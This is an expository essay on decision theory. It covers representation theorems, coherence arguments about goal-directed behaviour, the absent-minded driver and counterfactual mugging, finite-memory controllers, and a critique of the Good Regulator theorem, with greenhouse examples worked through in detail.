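Baccelli discusses a method that goes back to the economist Jacques Drèze. It requires that the decision maker can influence which state comes about. Suppose the greenhouse owner can put up a cover, at no cost, that lowers the probability of frost from 0.2 to 0.1. She will use it when she stands to lose from frost and leave it off when she stands to gain. An observer who wants to reweight her beliefs must now multiply the probability of frost by some factor $x$ and the probability of no frost by some factor $y$, using the same two factors with and without the cover. The new probabilities must add up to 1 in both cases:

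$$0.2x + 0.8y = 1, \qquad 0.1x + 0.9y = 1.$$

The only solution is $x = y = 1$, so there is no other pair to choose. With more states, the owner's influence must produce as many linearly independent sets of probabilities as there are states. The proof also assumes that utility does not depend on which act the owner is considering, though it may depend on the state. Otherwise the observer could use different factors for the two cases. Baccelli stresses that behaviour cannot establish this assumption either.

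He then finds the same algebra in a different case. Someone who is unsure about the weather might violate expected utility theory by holding several priors and judging each option by whichever prior makes it look worst. Different options then involve different probabilities, as they do with the cover, even though she has no influence on the weather. Under the same assumptions, her choices can reveal her set of priors. But an ordinary expected utility maximizer with no influence on the weather has only one prior, so there is never a second equation and her choices can't reveal her beliefs.

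Other axiom systems for state-dependent preferences do no better at showing that a particular prior is the right one. Karni and Mongin (2000) compare two in *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices*. One relies on an auxiliary probability that the theorist picks arbitrarily, so the prior it yields is not unique. The other yields a unique prior, but this can differ from Anscombe and Aumann's even when the preferences show no state-dependence.

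Even if only one set of probabilities and utilities fit a system's behaviour, they might not be the system's own. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, point out that one could represent a cash machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, but this would not make it one. In another example, Sherlock Holmes is an expected utility maximizer until a blow to the head gives him Moriarty's beliefs and desires but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants Irene Adler in danger and knows how to put her there, but he still acts to keep her safe. Because his preferences are unchanged, the representation theorem assigns him the same probabilities and utilities as before, even though they no longer match his beliefs and desires.

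Meacham and Weisberg argue that the theorem does not establish that beliefs and desires just are whatever makes the best sense of a person's choices. That is an extra assumption, and it would make Holmes's condition impossible. If it is a claim about psychology, they think the evidence counts against it. People who know that cockroaches are harmless still leave the room to avoid one, so belief and preference do not always go together as the theory requires. If it only stipulates how to use the word "belief", they find it uninteresting. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, agrees that the theorems do not show that the constructed probabilities must be someone's degrees of belief.

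The observer even partly chooses the form of the fitted numbers. Suppose a greenhouse computer stores its confidence in frost on a scale from 1 to 10, calculated as 9 times the probability plus 1, and heats when the result is above 3.7. This is the same as heating when the probability is above 0.3, so it behaves like the ordinary computer. But its numbers do not obey the laws of probability, and its rule does not average utilities. The philosopher Lyle Zynda wrote about such alternatives in 2000 and still defended using representation theorems to justify norms of rationality. Meacham and Weisberg think his defence fails.

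### Does everything maximize something?

So far the observer has had at least a rough idea of what the system might value. If she can instead assign rewards freely, she can make any policy optimal. Rohin Shah (2018) does this in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* by assigning a utility of 1 whenever the system takes the action its policy prescribes for the history so far, and 0 otherwise. The construction works equally well for the best greenhouse policy and for the backwards one, which heats only when the reading is not "cold".

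Shah's examples include a robot that only twitches and an agent that always picks the action whose name begins with "A". Nobody can exploit either of them, and they seem to have nothing to lose. He adds that such a system could even contain a part that predicts the future very accurately but has no effect on its actions. Being an expected utility maximizer in this sense therefore shows neither that a system has goals nor that it uses what it knows. Shah would draw a stronger conclusion from an explicitly represented utility function, because such a function must be fairly simple, and simple utility functions tend to produce goal-directed behaviour. But that would be evidence about the system's internals rather than its behaviour.

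*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, by Wentworth and David Lorell, answers the charge by letting the utility depend only on the final state. The system moves through a series of states. It chooses each action based on the time and the current state, and the next state follows with certainty. Under these rules, some policies are optimal only for a utility function that gives every final state the same value, and such a function makes every policy optimal.

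Suppose a trolley can move to any of three bays, A, B and C, at every step, and its policy is to stay where it is. If it starts in A, it could end in B but ends in A, so A must be worth at least as much as B. If it starts in B, the same reasoning shows that B must be worth at least as much as A, so the two have equal value. The same applies to C, so the policy fits only a utility function that gives all three bays the same value. If the trolley instead always goes to B, a utility function that gives B the highest value fits its policy.

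The general proof works backwards from the end. The value of an earlier state is the value of the best final state reachable from it, and an optimal policy moves to a next state with the highest value. If the policy moves to $x$ rather than $y$ from one state, and to $y$ rather than $x$ from another at the same time step, then $x$ and $y$ must have equal value. The final states that the policy reaches from them must also have equal value. If a chain of such equalities links all the final states, only the uniform utility function is consistent with the policy. Otherwise the final states fall into groups, and the observer can rank the groups by the policy's choices and number them in order. A similar result holds for nearly optimal policies, except that inconsistent choices then imply that the values are close, not equal.

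With this restriction, a system that makes long-term plans for things far away cannot have just any policy. According to the post, the objection that "anything maximizes something" usually comes from misunderstanding coherence. A footnote says that Shah is an exception, who knew the objection was misleading on its own and used it to make a different point.

But the theorem needs the whole policy, including what the system would do from states it never visits. If we watch the trolley only once and it stays in A, we can make its behaviour optimal by giving A the highest value. A commenter on the toy theorem has a related worry that we could take any system, find its long-term effects on some distant region, and choose a utility function that favours exactly those effects. Given the whole policy, the theorem rules this out for a trolley that stays put, but not for one that always ends in the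 same bay, or for a ball that always rolls to the bottom of a bowl.

The theorem also assumes a toy world in which everything is certain. Wentworth and Lorell write that the proof would fail if the system could not observe its current state, and that they would ideally like to derive the probabilities along with the values. Their result therefore answers Shah's objection about utilities but cannot help to find a world model.

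### What avoiding waste requires

People who use coherence arguments claim that any sufficiently capable system will come to look like an expected utility maximizer, because otherwise it will sometimes follow a dominated strategy, one that leaves it worse off by its own standards in some respect and better off in none. None of the theorems above has quite this conclusion. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's start from axioms about preferences and don't involve dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments do involve them, since they show that a bookmaker can offer a set of bets that is certain to lose money for anyone whose degrees of belief violate the laws of probability, but they constrain only beliefs. The complete class theorem is about dominated policies, but it takes the utility function as given, and so already assumes that the system can compare any two outcomes.

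This assumption, completeness, is difficult to derive from a dislike of waste. Suppose a nursery owner can save either her orchids or an old vine, and has no preference between them. If she were indifferent, she would prefer the orchids plus a dollar to the vine. If she still has no preference, her preferences are incomplete. She could then swap the orchids and the dollar for the vine, and later swap the vine for the orchids alone. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but she has lost a dollar.

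She can avoid this by never accepting anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Once she has given up the orchids and the dollar, she keeps the vine. If her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the offers, this rule protects her from every such trap without making her act against a preference, even though no utility function represents her preferences.

A defender of coherence arguments can fairly reply that an informal summary need not list every premise of a theorem. If the system's preferences are complete and transitive, the complete class theorem does connect expected utility with avoiding dominated policies. But the argument then needs a separate reason to expect complete preferences. Shah had already argued, more generally, that coherence gives us no reason to think a system has preferences over outcomes at all.

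The toy theorem suggests a more ambitious reply, which is that a system usually has *revealed* preferences, the ones we can read off its choices, and coherence applies to those. But the theorem covers only policies that depend on the time and the current state, and whether the nursery owner gives up the vine for the orchids depends on what she has turned down before. If we counted her memory as part of the state, the final states would include her memories of past offers, and a utility function that can depend on these is closer to the unrestricted ones in Shah's construction.

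Incomplete preferences also make it harder to say what the system believes. Robert Nau's *Shape of Incomplete Preferences* drops completeness and state-independence from Anscombe and Aumann's axioms. A set of pairs then represents the preferences, and each pair consists of a probability distribution and a state-dependent utility function.

### A market that nobody can exploit

Two traders are enough to reproduce Wentworth's puzzle about markets. Suppose Alice and Bob own 90 apples and 90 loaves between them. Alice's utility is twice the logarithm of her apples plus the logarithm of her loaves, and Bob's is the other way round. They have made a large bet, and after settling it they trade with each other until neither wants to trade any more. Depending on who won, they might end up like this:

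| | Alice has | Bob has | An apple is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice won the bet | 80 apples, 60 loaves | 10 apples, 30 loaves | 1.5 loaves |
| Bob won the bet | 30 apples, 10 loaves | 60 apples, 80 loaves | 0.67 loaves |

Now an outsider offers an apple for a loaf. If Alice won, she will accept, but if Bob won, neither of them will. The market owns 90 apples and 90 loaves in both cases, so a utility function over its total holdings would have to rank 91 apples and 89 loaves both above and below what it has now, which is impossible.

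Nevertheless, the outsider cannot take apples and loaves from the market for nothing. Alice and Bob accept only trades that leave them no worse off by their own standards, and they have already made every trade that would benefit them both. If the outsider could leave with some of their goods for nothing, they could have divided those goods between themselves and been better off, so they would not have finished trading.

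Describing outcomes in more detail, by who owns what, removes the conflict over the 90 apples and 90 loaves. But it doesn't make the market a single maximizer, because the market can still pass up a certain gain. Suppose one offer would take an apple from Alice and give Bob two loaves, and another would give Alice three apples and take two loaves from Bob. Alice refuses the first and Bob refuses the second. If they had accepted both, Alice would have gained two apples and Bob would have lost nothing. In effect, the market has incomplete preferences, because each trader can veto a change and neither can overrule the other.

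If Alice and Bob could foresee both offers, they could agree to accept them and share the extra apples. Traders who always made such deals and had a settled rule for dividing the gains might well behave like a single maximizer. But we can't assume every collection of parts will do this. The processes that compete for energy inside a bacterium have no obvious way to negotiate compensation, so even the as-if reading may fail for the bacterium if we insist on a utility function over its total resources.

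### Why the as-if reading is cheap

None of these difficulties arise for the greenhouse wire, since we know that its policy is the best one for the observer's prior and costs. The observer can predict exactly the same behaviour from the reweighted pair, which has a prior of 0.5. The two pairs give different predictions only if someone can change the prior without changing the costs, or the costs without changing the prior. Suppose we build two computers, one for each pair, and then correct both priors to the recorded frequency of 0.2 without changing the costs. The first computer behaves as before. After a "cold" reading, the second calculates an expected cost of 2.89 for heating and 2.12 for not heating, so it never heats again.

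The two computers therefore had different beliefs all along, even though no record of their behaviour could have shown it. The wire has no prior that could be corrected. An observer can describe it with either pair of probabilities and utilities, or with any of infinitely many others, and no behaviour of the wire would contradict her. The as-if reading is easy to satisfy because it doesn't require the system to contain anything that the observer's numbers could misdescribe.

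## When is the best policy from outside also the best choice by the system's own beliefs?

A greenhouse computer with the correct prior of 0.2 follows the best policy without comparing policies. Each night it compares only heating and not heating, given that night's reading, while the observer compares whole policies before any reading comes in. The two methods give the same answer in the greenhouse, and a short proof based on two assumptions explains why. If either assumption fails, a system with correct probabilities may calculate, when it has to act, that the action the best policy requires has lower expected utility than another.

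### One observation at a time

Recall that the score of a policy can be written as a sum with one term for each observation:

$$V(\pi) = \sum_{o} P(o)\, E\big[u(s,\pi(o)) \,\big|\, o\big].$$

The term for $o$ contains only the action for $o$. Suppose that on some observation that can occur, a policy picks an action with lower expected utility under the posterior than an available alternative. Switching to the alternative raises that term without changing the others, so the policy was not the best. Conversely, if the policy picks a best action on every observation, no term can be higher, so neither can the sum. So a policy is best exactly when it picks a best action under each posterior (ignoring observations that never occur).

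In the greenhouse, heating after a "cold" reading contributes 0.34 × 3 = 1.02 to the expected loss, and leaving the heater off after the other reading contributes 0.66 × 0.30 = 0.20. The wire's total expected loss is therefore 1.22.

The first assumption is that the policy can set the action for each observation separately. In a repeated task, it must be able to do this for each history, since the system may need to respond differently to the same reading on different nights. The second assumption is that the payoff after one observation doesn't depend on what the system would do after a different one.

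The split also needs a score that averages over outcomes. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* leaves open whether its result for expected utility carries over to a regulator that minimizes the entropy of outcomes, because the decision for one input might then affect the best choice for another. This happens in the greenhouse. If the heater comes on after "cold", also heating after the other reading lowers the entropy from 1.05 bits to 0. If it stays off after "cold", heating after the other reading raises the entropy from 0.72 bits to 1.26. The posterior after the second reading is the same in both cases, so it doesn't determine which action is better.

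### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a man in a bar planning his drive home. To get home, which is worth 4, he must take the second highway exit. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and at an exit he can't remember whether he has already passed one. He knows all this.

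His two possible histories at an exit, "I have passed none" and "I have passed one", have to share an action, so the first assumption fails. The most he can choose is a probability $p$ of continuing, which applies at both exits. His expected payoff is

$$V(p) = 4p(1-p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2.$$

The expected payoff is highest at $p = 2/3$, where it equals 4/3. Always continuing gives 1 and always exiting gives 0, so randomizing helps him, although it never helps in the greenhouse. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that randomizing at the moment of action can beat every deterministic policy only if the decision maker can meet two situations on the same route that it can't tell apart.

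Now he reaches an exit and asks himself where he is. On every three trips he passes the first exit three times and reaches the second twice on average, so he gives the first exit a probability of 3/5. He then considers a new probability $q$ of continuing, to apply from here on. If he is at the first exit, it will govern both choices. If he is at the second, only one is left. His expected payoff is

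$$\tfrac{3}{5}(4q - 3q^2) + \tfrac{2}{5}(4 - 3q),$$

which is highest at $q = 1/3$. He expects 1.8 from the new plan and 1.6 from the old one. He has learned nothing, since he always knew he would reach an exit, and he wants what he wanted in the bar. Yet he would now like to change his mind.

If he always continued with probability 1/3, he would average 1 per trip instead of 4/3. The calculation goes wrong because it keeps the belief of 3/5 that he is at the first exit, which is correct if he has been continuing with probability 2/3, while changing that probability to 1/3. If he is now at the second exit, he presumably reasoned the same way at the first. A driver who had been using 1/3 all along would assign probability 3/4 to being at the first exit, and would then prefer to continue with probability 1/2. The only plan he would not want to change after reasoning this way is to continue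 with probability 4/9, which averages about 1.19.

Without a random device, the driver should plan to continue, for a payoff of 1. At an exit, he then believes he is equally likely to be at either one, so leaving has an expected payoff of 2. But this reasoning is circular, because if he is the kind of driver who leaves, he must be at the first exit, where leaving is worth 0.

### Holding the other exit fixed

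Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is a paradox. They argue that a driver at one exit can determine only what he does there. He knows the same reasoning will apply at the other exit, but he can't change the choice there. He should therefore treat the probability of 2/3 at the other exit as given and consider only his action at the current one.

If he exits, he gets 4 with probability 2/5 and nothing otherwise, which is worth 1.6. If he continues from the first exit, he will get 4 with probability 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3, an average of 2. If he continues from the second, he gets 1. Continuing is therefore worth

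$$\tfrac{3}{5} \times 2 + \tfrac{2}{5} \times 1 = 1.6.$$

The two actions are worth the same, so he has no reason to depart from his plan. Piccione and Rubinstein call this approach "modified multiself consistency". They prove that a best policy always passes the test if the system forms its beliefs by counting visits, as the driver did.

A policy that passes need not be the best, however. Suppose a forgetful man has to set two dials, one after the other, and can't recall the first when he gets to the second. He earns 2 if both point right, 1 if both point left and nothing if they differ. If he plans to turn both left, turning left is his best choice at each dial, given that the other is also turned left. The proof for the greenhouse worked in both directions, but here only one direction holds, so a system could make every choice correctly by its own beliefs and still earn only half the available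 payoff.

Not everyone accepted that the other choice should be held fixed, either. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, their survey of the replies, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) ask why a driver should treat changing his action now as no evidence about what he will do in identical circumstances a few minutes later. Itzhak Gilboa, in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, reformulates the problem with two agents, so that neither meets the same situation twice on one route. Chance decides which of them acts first. If they behave alike, their best response to each other is again to continue with probability 2/3. But as Piccione and Rubinstein point out, this game has another equilibrium in which one agent always exits and the other always continues, for an average payoff of 2. No single driver could achieve that, so the game isn't quite the same problem.

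In a blog post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Wei Dai asks why the driver doesn't just recompute the plan he made in the bar and carry it out. Agents that follow Dai's updateless decision theory do this. They choose the whole policy with the highest expected utility, and in this problem they never use the probability of being at the first exit. Dai admits in the comments that leaving out this probability seems unsatisfying as an account of what the driver should believe.

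### Where the disagreement is about beliefs

People who favor re-planning and people who favor holding the other exit fixed can agree on the probability of 3/5 and still recommend different actions, because they disagree about the rule of choice. But the probability can also be challenged.

Piccione and Rubinstein consider an alternative, which gives each complete trip its probability and divides it equally among the exits on that trip. When the driver continues with probability 2/3, a third of his trips include only the first exit and two thirds include both, so the first exit gets 1/3 from the short trips and half of 2/3 from the long ones, for a total probability of 2/3. If he holds his policy at the other exit fixed, exiting is now worth 4/3 and continuing is worth 5/3, and he no longer wants to follow the best policy. Aumann and his colleagues' reconciliation therefore depends on the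 right beliefs as well as the right rule.

A betting argument counts against dividing each trip's probability equally among its checkpoints. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a traveller passes one checkpoint or two, and at every checkpoint she can take a bet that wins 1.10 dollars if there is only one and loses a dollar if there are two. If she divides the probability this way, she thinks the two cases are equally likely and accepts. But she accepts twice when there are two checkpoints, so she is equally likely to win 1.10 dollars or lose 2. If she had weighted each case by its number of visits, she would have refused. In *Lost memories and useless coins*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz (2015) combines two ways of assigning these probabilities with two rules of choice and gets a different solution from each of the four combinations.

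Counting visits can also mislead a driver if he maximizes the average payoff per exit instead of per trip. A commenter on Dai's post lets the belief change with the plan, so a driver who continues with probability $p$ assigns probability $1/(1+p)$ to being at the first exit. The expected payoff at an exit is then highest at about $p = 0.53$. The commenter explains that this calculation counts a trip through both exits twice, even though it pays only once. Milano and Perea (2024), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, nevertheless defend a probability that differs from almost all earlier answers.

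An agent's probabilities can change without new information while her plans and choices stay consistent. *The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) describes a passenger in a car that leaves the highway with probability 1/2 at each of two exits. At the start, she gives the car a probability of 1/4 of passing both. At an exit, if she can't tell which one it is, her probability is 1/3. A 30-dollar ticket that pays 100 dollars if the car passes both is therefore a bad buy at the start and a good one at an exit. Buying one at every exit earns her 5 dollars on average, because she holds two tickets whenever the car gets past the first exit. At the start she would therefore plan to buy at every exit, and at each exit she still chooses to buy.

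### A controller with four memory states

Any system with limited memory shares some of the absent-minded driver's problem, because it must respond the same way to many different histories. The best policy under such a limit can look irrational to someone who remembers everything.

Suppose the nursery chain opens a greenhouse in a new valley, which is either cold or mild with equal probability. Each night a controller receives a reading of "cold" or "mild", which is correct with probability 0.7. Each morning it recommends hardy or tender seedlings, and its score is the share of mornings on which the recommendation suits the valley. With unlimited memory, it could count the readings and would eventually be right almost always. But it has only four memory states, numbered 1 to 4, and no clock. A cold reading moves it up one state unless it is already in state 4, and a mild reading moves it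 down one unless it is already in state 1. It recommends hardy seedlings in states 3 and 4.

Write $r$ for 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. If the valley is cold, the controller spends its time in the four states in the proportions $1 : r : r^2 : r^3$ over the long run, and is right on 84.5 percent of mornings. Now make states 1 and 4 sticky, so that the controller leaves them on only one contrary reading in ten, chosen at random. The proportions become $1 : 0.1r : 0.1r^2 : r^3$, and it is right on 91.5 percent of mornings. If it leaves on one contrary reading in a hundred, the figure is 92.6 percent. The limit is 92.7 percent, and a theorem published by Martin Hellman and Thomas Cover in 1970 implies that no fixed rule with four states can beat it. (The stickier controllers take longer to recover from an unlucky start, which costs nothing in the long-run average but would matter over a short period.)

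Someone who watched the sticky controller would probably call it biased. Once it reaches state 4, it ignores nearly all evidence for a mild valley. Two identical controllers, one in state 1 and the other in state 4, could receive the same mixed readings for days and keep making opposite recommendations.

Wilson (2014), in *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing*, derives several such patterns, including confirmation bias and polarization, from the best finite-memory rule for a person who must eventually choose between two actions. Tai-Wei Hu, an economist who has extended this work, writes that Wilson's model is a recent version of Hellman and Cover's and that its decision maker responds only to extreme signals. Wilson's supplement proves that, under a stated condition, one more memory state strictly raises the best payoff. In the valley, a fifth state would raise the limit from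 92.7 to 96.7 percent.

Whether the controller's choices fit "its beliefs" depends on what information we condition on. The controller might be in state 4, and so recommend hardy seedlings, when the probability of a cold valley given everything it has ever received is 0.2. But it no longer has that history. Given only that it is in state 4, the long-run probability of a cold valley is 0.93, and given state 3 it is 0.70. Stickiness only makes the controller spend more of its time in the more reliable states, without changing these probabilities.

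When a contrary reading arrives in state 4, the probability given the state and the reading falls from 0.93 to 0.84. None of the four states corresponds to 0.84. On the scale of log odds, where independent pieces of evidence add up, 0.84 is exactly halfway between states 3 and 4, so the controller has to round up or down. If it rounds down, one more misleading reading will change its recommendation. It usually avoids this by rounding up. Hardy seedlings are still the better choice at 0.84, so its recommendation is right given the only evidence it has left.

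Wilson treats each memory state in each period as a separate player in a game, much as Aumann and his colleagues treat the two exits. Under the best rule, these players act as if they were maximizing expected payoffs. So the apparent conflict is mainly over which beliefs to attribute to the system. An observer with the full record attributes a belief of 0.2 and sees bias, but even the best policy available to a four-state controller could not match that record.

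Some tasks leave no conflict at all. Chatterjee and Hu (2021) ask in which environments a finite automaton can still carry out the optimal Bayesian analysis. The original greenhouse, where a switch with no memory is enough, is an easy example. In the other environments, they find that good simplifications ignore some of the information and also ignore small differences between environments. (What a memory limit forces a regulator to store is a further question, which successors of the Good Regulator theorem address.)

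### Payoffs for what one would have done

An insurer can make the second assumption fail in an ordinary greenhouse. Suppose the owner is growing the hardier crop, which loses 5 in a frost, for one night. A computer that goes by the posterior then leaves the heater off even after "cold", for an expected utility of −1. But the insurer inspected the controller that afternoon, and will pay the owner 0.5 if the controller would heat on "cold" and the reading is *not* "cold". Heating on "cold" now has an expected utility of −0.79, because the payment adds 0.33 on average and the extra heating lowers expected utility by only 0.12. But once the sensor reads "cold", the owner can no longer receive the payment, so heating has a lower expected utility than leaving the heater off.

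Counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment that Vladimir Nesov posed in 2009, has the same structure with higher stakes. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks you for $100. If it lands heads, he gives you $10,000, but only if he predicts that you would have paid on tails. You have just learned that the coin landed tails, and you must decide whether to pay.

Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth an average of 4,950 dollars, and being someone who refuses is worth nothing. The predictor doesn't even have to be very reliable. If he is right with probability $q$ whichever kind of person he faces, paying is the better policy whenever $q$ exceeds 0.505. After the toss, paying leaves you 100 dollars poorer and refusing costs nothing. The proof in the greenhouse fails because your action on tails appears in the payoff for heads as well:

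$$V(\pi) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,u(\text{heads}, \pi(\text{tails})) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,u(\text{tails}, \pi(\text{tails})).$$

In the mugging case, nobody disputes the person's beliefs. She knew the coin was fair, and now she knows it landed tails. She also knows where she is, so she can't escape the conflict by adopting better probabilities or by counting visits differently. The absent-minded driver's difficulty, by contrast, begins with not knowing where he is. *Absent-Minded Driver Dilemma* notes that his problem is entirely of his own making, with no outside predictor involved.

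People who evaluate policies say she should pay. Under updateless decision theory, she should follow the policy that was best under the prior, giving full weight to the 10,000 dollars even though she knows she won't receive it. Its defenders argue that she would have wanted to be someone who pays if she had thought about it beforehand, and that a decision theory is poor if she would want to replace it before every such game. Piccione and Rubinstein take a similar view of the driver in their original paper, calling commitment to the best plan "obviously the normative rule of behavior", although they are undecided about how to resolve the paradox.

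People who evaluate acts say she should refuse. They can agree that she would have done well to sign a binding contract before the toss, but she signed nothing, and they see no reason to pay for a prize she has already missed. Causal decision theory, which judges an act by its effects, gives this answer. Evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what it is evidence for, gives the same answer once she has taken the result of the toss into account, since paying is then evidence only that she will be 100 dollars poorer. The two sides disagree about whether outcomes she now knows to be impossible should still count.

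The policy view also needs a rule for which prior counts. Another predictor might reward people who refuse to pay, so whether she should pay depends on how probable each predictor seemed before she had met either. If she had never thought about predictors, she may not have had a prior to go back to. (A predictor who inspects a system's program also raises problems of self-reference for the system's own model.) The act view avoids the need to choose an earlier prior, but its followers predictably end up with less money on average.

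When a system's probabilities are correct, whether it maximizes expected utility from outside depends on its decision rule. Suppose two computers both have the observer's complete model of the mugging, but one evaluates acts after updating and the other evaluates policies under the prior. The first refuses to pay and averages 0 dollars. Every probability it uses is right, so it fails for a different reason from the greenhouse computer with a prior of 0.05. The second pays and averages 4,950 dollars. But an observer who saw it only after tails, and assumed that it chose each act by its current beliefs, would conclude that it either misunderstood the coin or wanted to lose 100 dollars.

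## What does the Good Regulator theorem prove?

Both computers in the mugging had a model of the game because we gave them one. With most systems, we first have to find out whether they have a model. Many people take the Good Regulator theorem to show that any successful system has one. In cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, a regulator is the part that acts on a system to keep an outcome within bounds.

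The theorem in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) is correct, but much weaker than the title. The paper claims that a regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates. It concludes that anyone who wants to regulate well has to make a model, so the brain, which regulates for its owner's survival, must model its environment. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) says that this principle underpins theories of the brain as a predictor, but adds that the existing proofs cover only limited settings.

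### States, actions and outcomes

In the theorem, a system is in some state $S$, a regulator produces an output $R$, and the two together determine an outcome $Z$. One of Conant and Ashby's examples is a hunter shooting at a pheasant. The pheasant's flight and the gun's behaviour belong to $S$, events in the hunter's brain belong to $R$, and $Z$ is whether the shot hits.

For a smaller example, take a greenhouse that has roof vents as well as a heater. The weather is freezing on 20 percent of days, mild on 50 percent and hot on 30 percent, and the crop fares as follows:

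| | Freezing | Mild | Hot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | healthy | scorched | scorched |
| Do nothing | frozen | healthy | scorched |
| Open the vents | frozen | healthy | healthy |

The regulator sees the weather and picks an action, possibly with some randomness, so its policy is a set of probabilities $P(r \mid s)$.

Conant and Ashby consider three measures of success. We could list the good outcomes and ask whether the regulator always produces one of them, or we could measure how far the outcomes stray from a target on a numerical scale. They choose the entropy of the outcome instead, because it needs no scale and so also applies to outcomes like the species of fish in a trawl. The entropy is

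$$H(Z) = -\sum_z P(z)\log_2 P(z).$$

The entropy $H(Z)$ is 0 if one outcome is certain. With three possible outcomes, it reaches its maximum of about 1.58 bits when all three are equally likely. In the theorem, an optimal regulator is one that makes $H(Z)$ as low as possible.

### The lemma and the last step

The proof rests on one property of entropy. Suppose two outcomes have probabilities $a$ and $b$, with $a \ge b$, and we move an amount $\delta$ from the less likely outcome to the more likely one. The entropy then changes at the rate

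$$\log_2 \frac{b-\delta}{a+\delta},$$

which is negative for any $\delta$ between 0 and $b$. Making the probabilities more unequal therefore always lowers the entropy.

Suppose that in some state a regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another, and that the two actions lead to different outcomes. One of those outcomes must be at least as likely overall as the other. If the regulator always took the action that leads to it in that state, probability would move to it from the other outcome and the entropy would fall, so the regulator was not optimal. This proves Conant and Ashby's lemma that all the actions an optimal regulator ever takes in a given state lead to the same outcome. $Z$ is therefore a function of $S$.

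Suppose the greenhouse regulator heats on freezing days, opens the vents on hot days, and tosses a coin on mild days to decide between heating and doing nothing. The crop is healthy 75 percent of the time and scorched 25 percent of the time, so the entropy of the outcome is 0.81 bits. If the regulator instead always does nothing on mild days, the crop is always healthy and the entropy is 0.

The lemma still allows some randomness. On a mild day, the crop is healthy whether the regulator does nothing or opens the vents, so a regulator that tosses a coin between those two also achieves an entropy of 0. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator unnecessarily complex. We can pick either action and have the regulator always take it on mild days without changing the outcome. Once we do this for every state, exactly one action remains for each, so $R = h(S)$ for some function $h$. The theorem proves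 only that the simplest optimal regulator's output is a function of the system's state.

Conant and Ashby accept that other regulators may do equally well without being functions of the state, but all of these contain needless randomness. They also allow the probabilities of the states to change slowly, and the best function then changes too.

### What "model" means here

Conant and Ashby knew that the word "model" is hard to define. Their examples include a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral, a relief map of Switzerland with exaggerated heights, and a subway map on which only the connections are right, and they find no natural boundary between models and everything else. They write that "isomorphism" is no better, since it has about as many definitions, and one might seem able to make almost any claim true by adjusting them. They settle on the relation in the theorem, under which a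 regulator is a model of a system if the regulator's actions are the system's states "as seen through a mapping".

This relation is much looser than a usual isomorphism, which matches the parts of two things one to one. If the greenhouse regulator opens the vents on both mild and hot days, nobody can tell from the vents which kind of day it is. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* points out that the function can also be the identity, so a regulator that just passes on whatever it receives would count as a model of a system of any complexity. Alfred Harwood (2024), in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, adds that in some settings the best regulator does the same thing in every state, and he doesn't think it makes sense to call that a model.

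Another fault is that the regulator can see $S$. Wentworth notes that the paper first describes a regulator with its own input but then, without any mention of the change, proves a result about one that chooses its action directly from the state. With that assumption, the conclusion has very little to do with regulating well. The output of any deterministic device that responds only to the weather is a function of the weather, even if the device opens the vents in a freeze and heats on hot days. The proof uses optimality only to show that a regulator loses nothing by giving up randomness.

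Wentworth's first repair gives the regulator an input $X$ that determines $S$. Suppose the greenhouse regulator receives a photograph of the sky that always reveals the weather. Thousands of different photographs show mild weather, and a regulator could respond differently to each of them. The simplest optimal one treats them all alike. This restricts its behaviour, but it need not identify the weather before choosing an action, since a table that lists the same action for every mild-weather photograph would meet the same condition.

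Low entropy also doesn't mean a good outcome. Suppose the heater has a full-power setting that scorches the crop in any weather. A regulator that always uses this setting kills the crop every day. The outcome never varies, so its entropy is 0, and the regulator is optimal with no needless randomness. Daniel Scholten, who wrote a long primer on the theorem, gives the example of a thermostat that reliably holds a room at 350°F, and Harwood repeats it.

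The fault doesn't depend on such an odd setting. Remove the full-power setting, and suppose instead that the vents rust shut, so that the crop scorches on every hot day whatever the regulator does. If it heats on freezing days and does nothing on mild ones, the crop is healthy 70 percent of the time, and the entropy is 0.88 bits. If it heats on mild days as well, the crop is scorched 80 percent of the time and the entropy falls to 0.72 bits. By Conant and Ashby's criterion, the second regulator is better. (If it also left the heater off in a freeze, so that the crop died every day, it would still score 0.72.)

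Harwood treats low entropy as necessary or desirable in a good regulator, but not sufficient. Even "necessary" seems too strong, because the grower in the greenhouse with the rusted vents is better off with the higher entropy.

Readers have also struggled with the paper itself. The mathematician John Baez got stuck on its notation, could not find a clear statement of the hypotheses and conclusion, and worked from his own guess at the theorem's core. Wentworth writes that its title and summary may be the most misleading he has seen on a mathematics paper. Harwood, more mildly, calls the result a neat theorem about random variables and entropy that reveals little about models and gives at most a necessary condition for having one. Others have tried to rebuild the idea with newer mathematics. Ruffini treats the world and the regulator as one computer program, and Crutchfield, in *Requisite Complexity*,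 reinterprets the 1970 paper in light of later work on nonlinear dynamics and information theory.

### Expected utility and imperfect information

Wentworth's second repair drops the assumption that the regulator can work out the state, and replaces entropy with expected utility. The regulator receives an input $x$, such as a sensor reading, that may leave the state uncertain. The input has no effect on the outcome except through the state and the regulator's own action. The expected utility of action $r$ after input $x$ is then

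$$E[u \mid x, r] = \sum_s P(s \mid x) \sum_z P(z \mid s, r)\, u(z).$$

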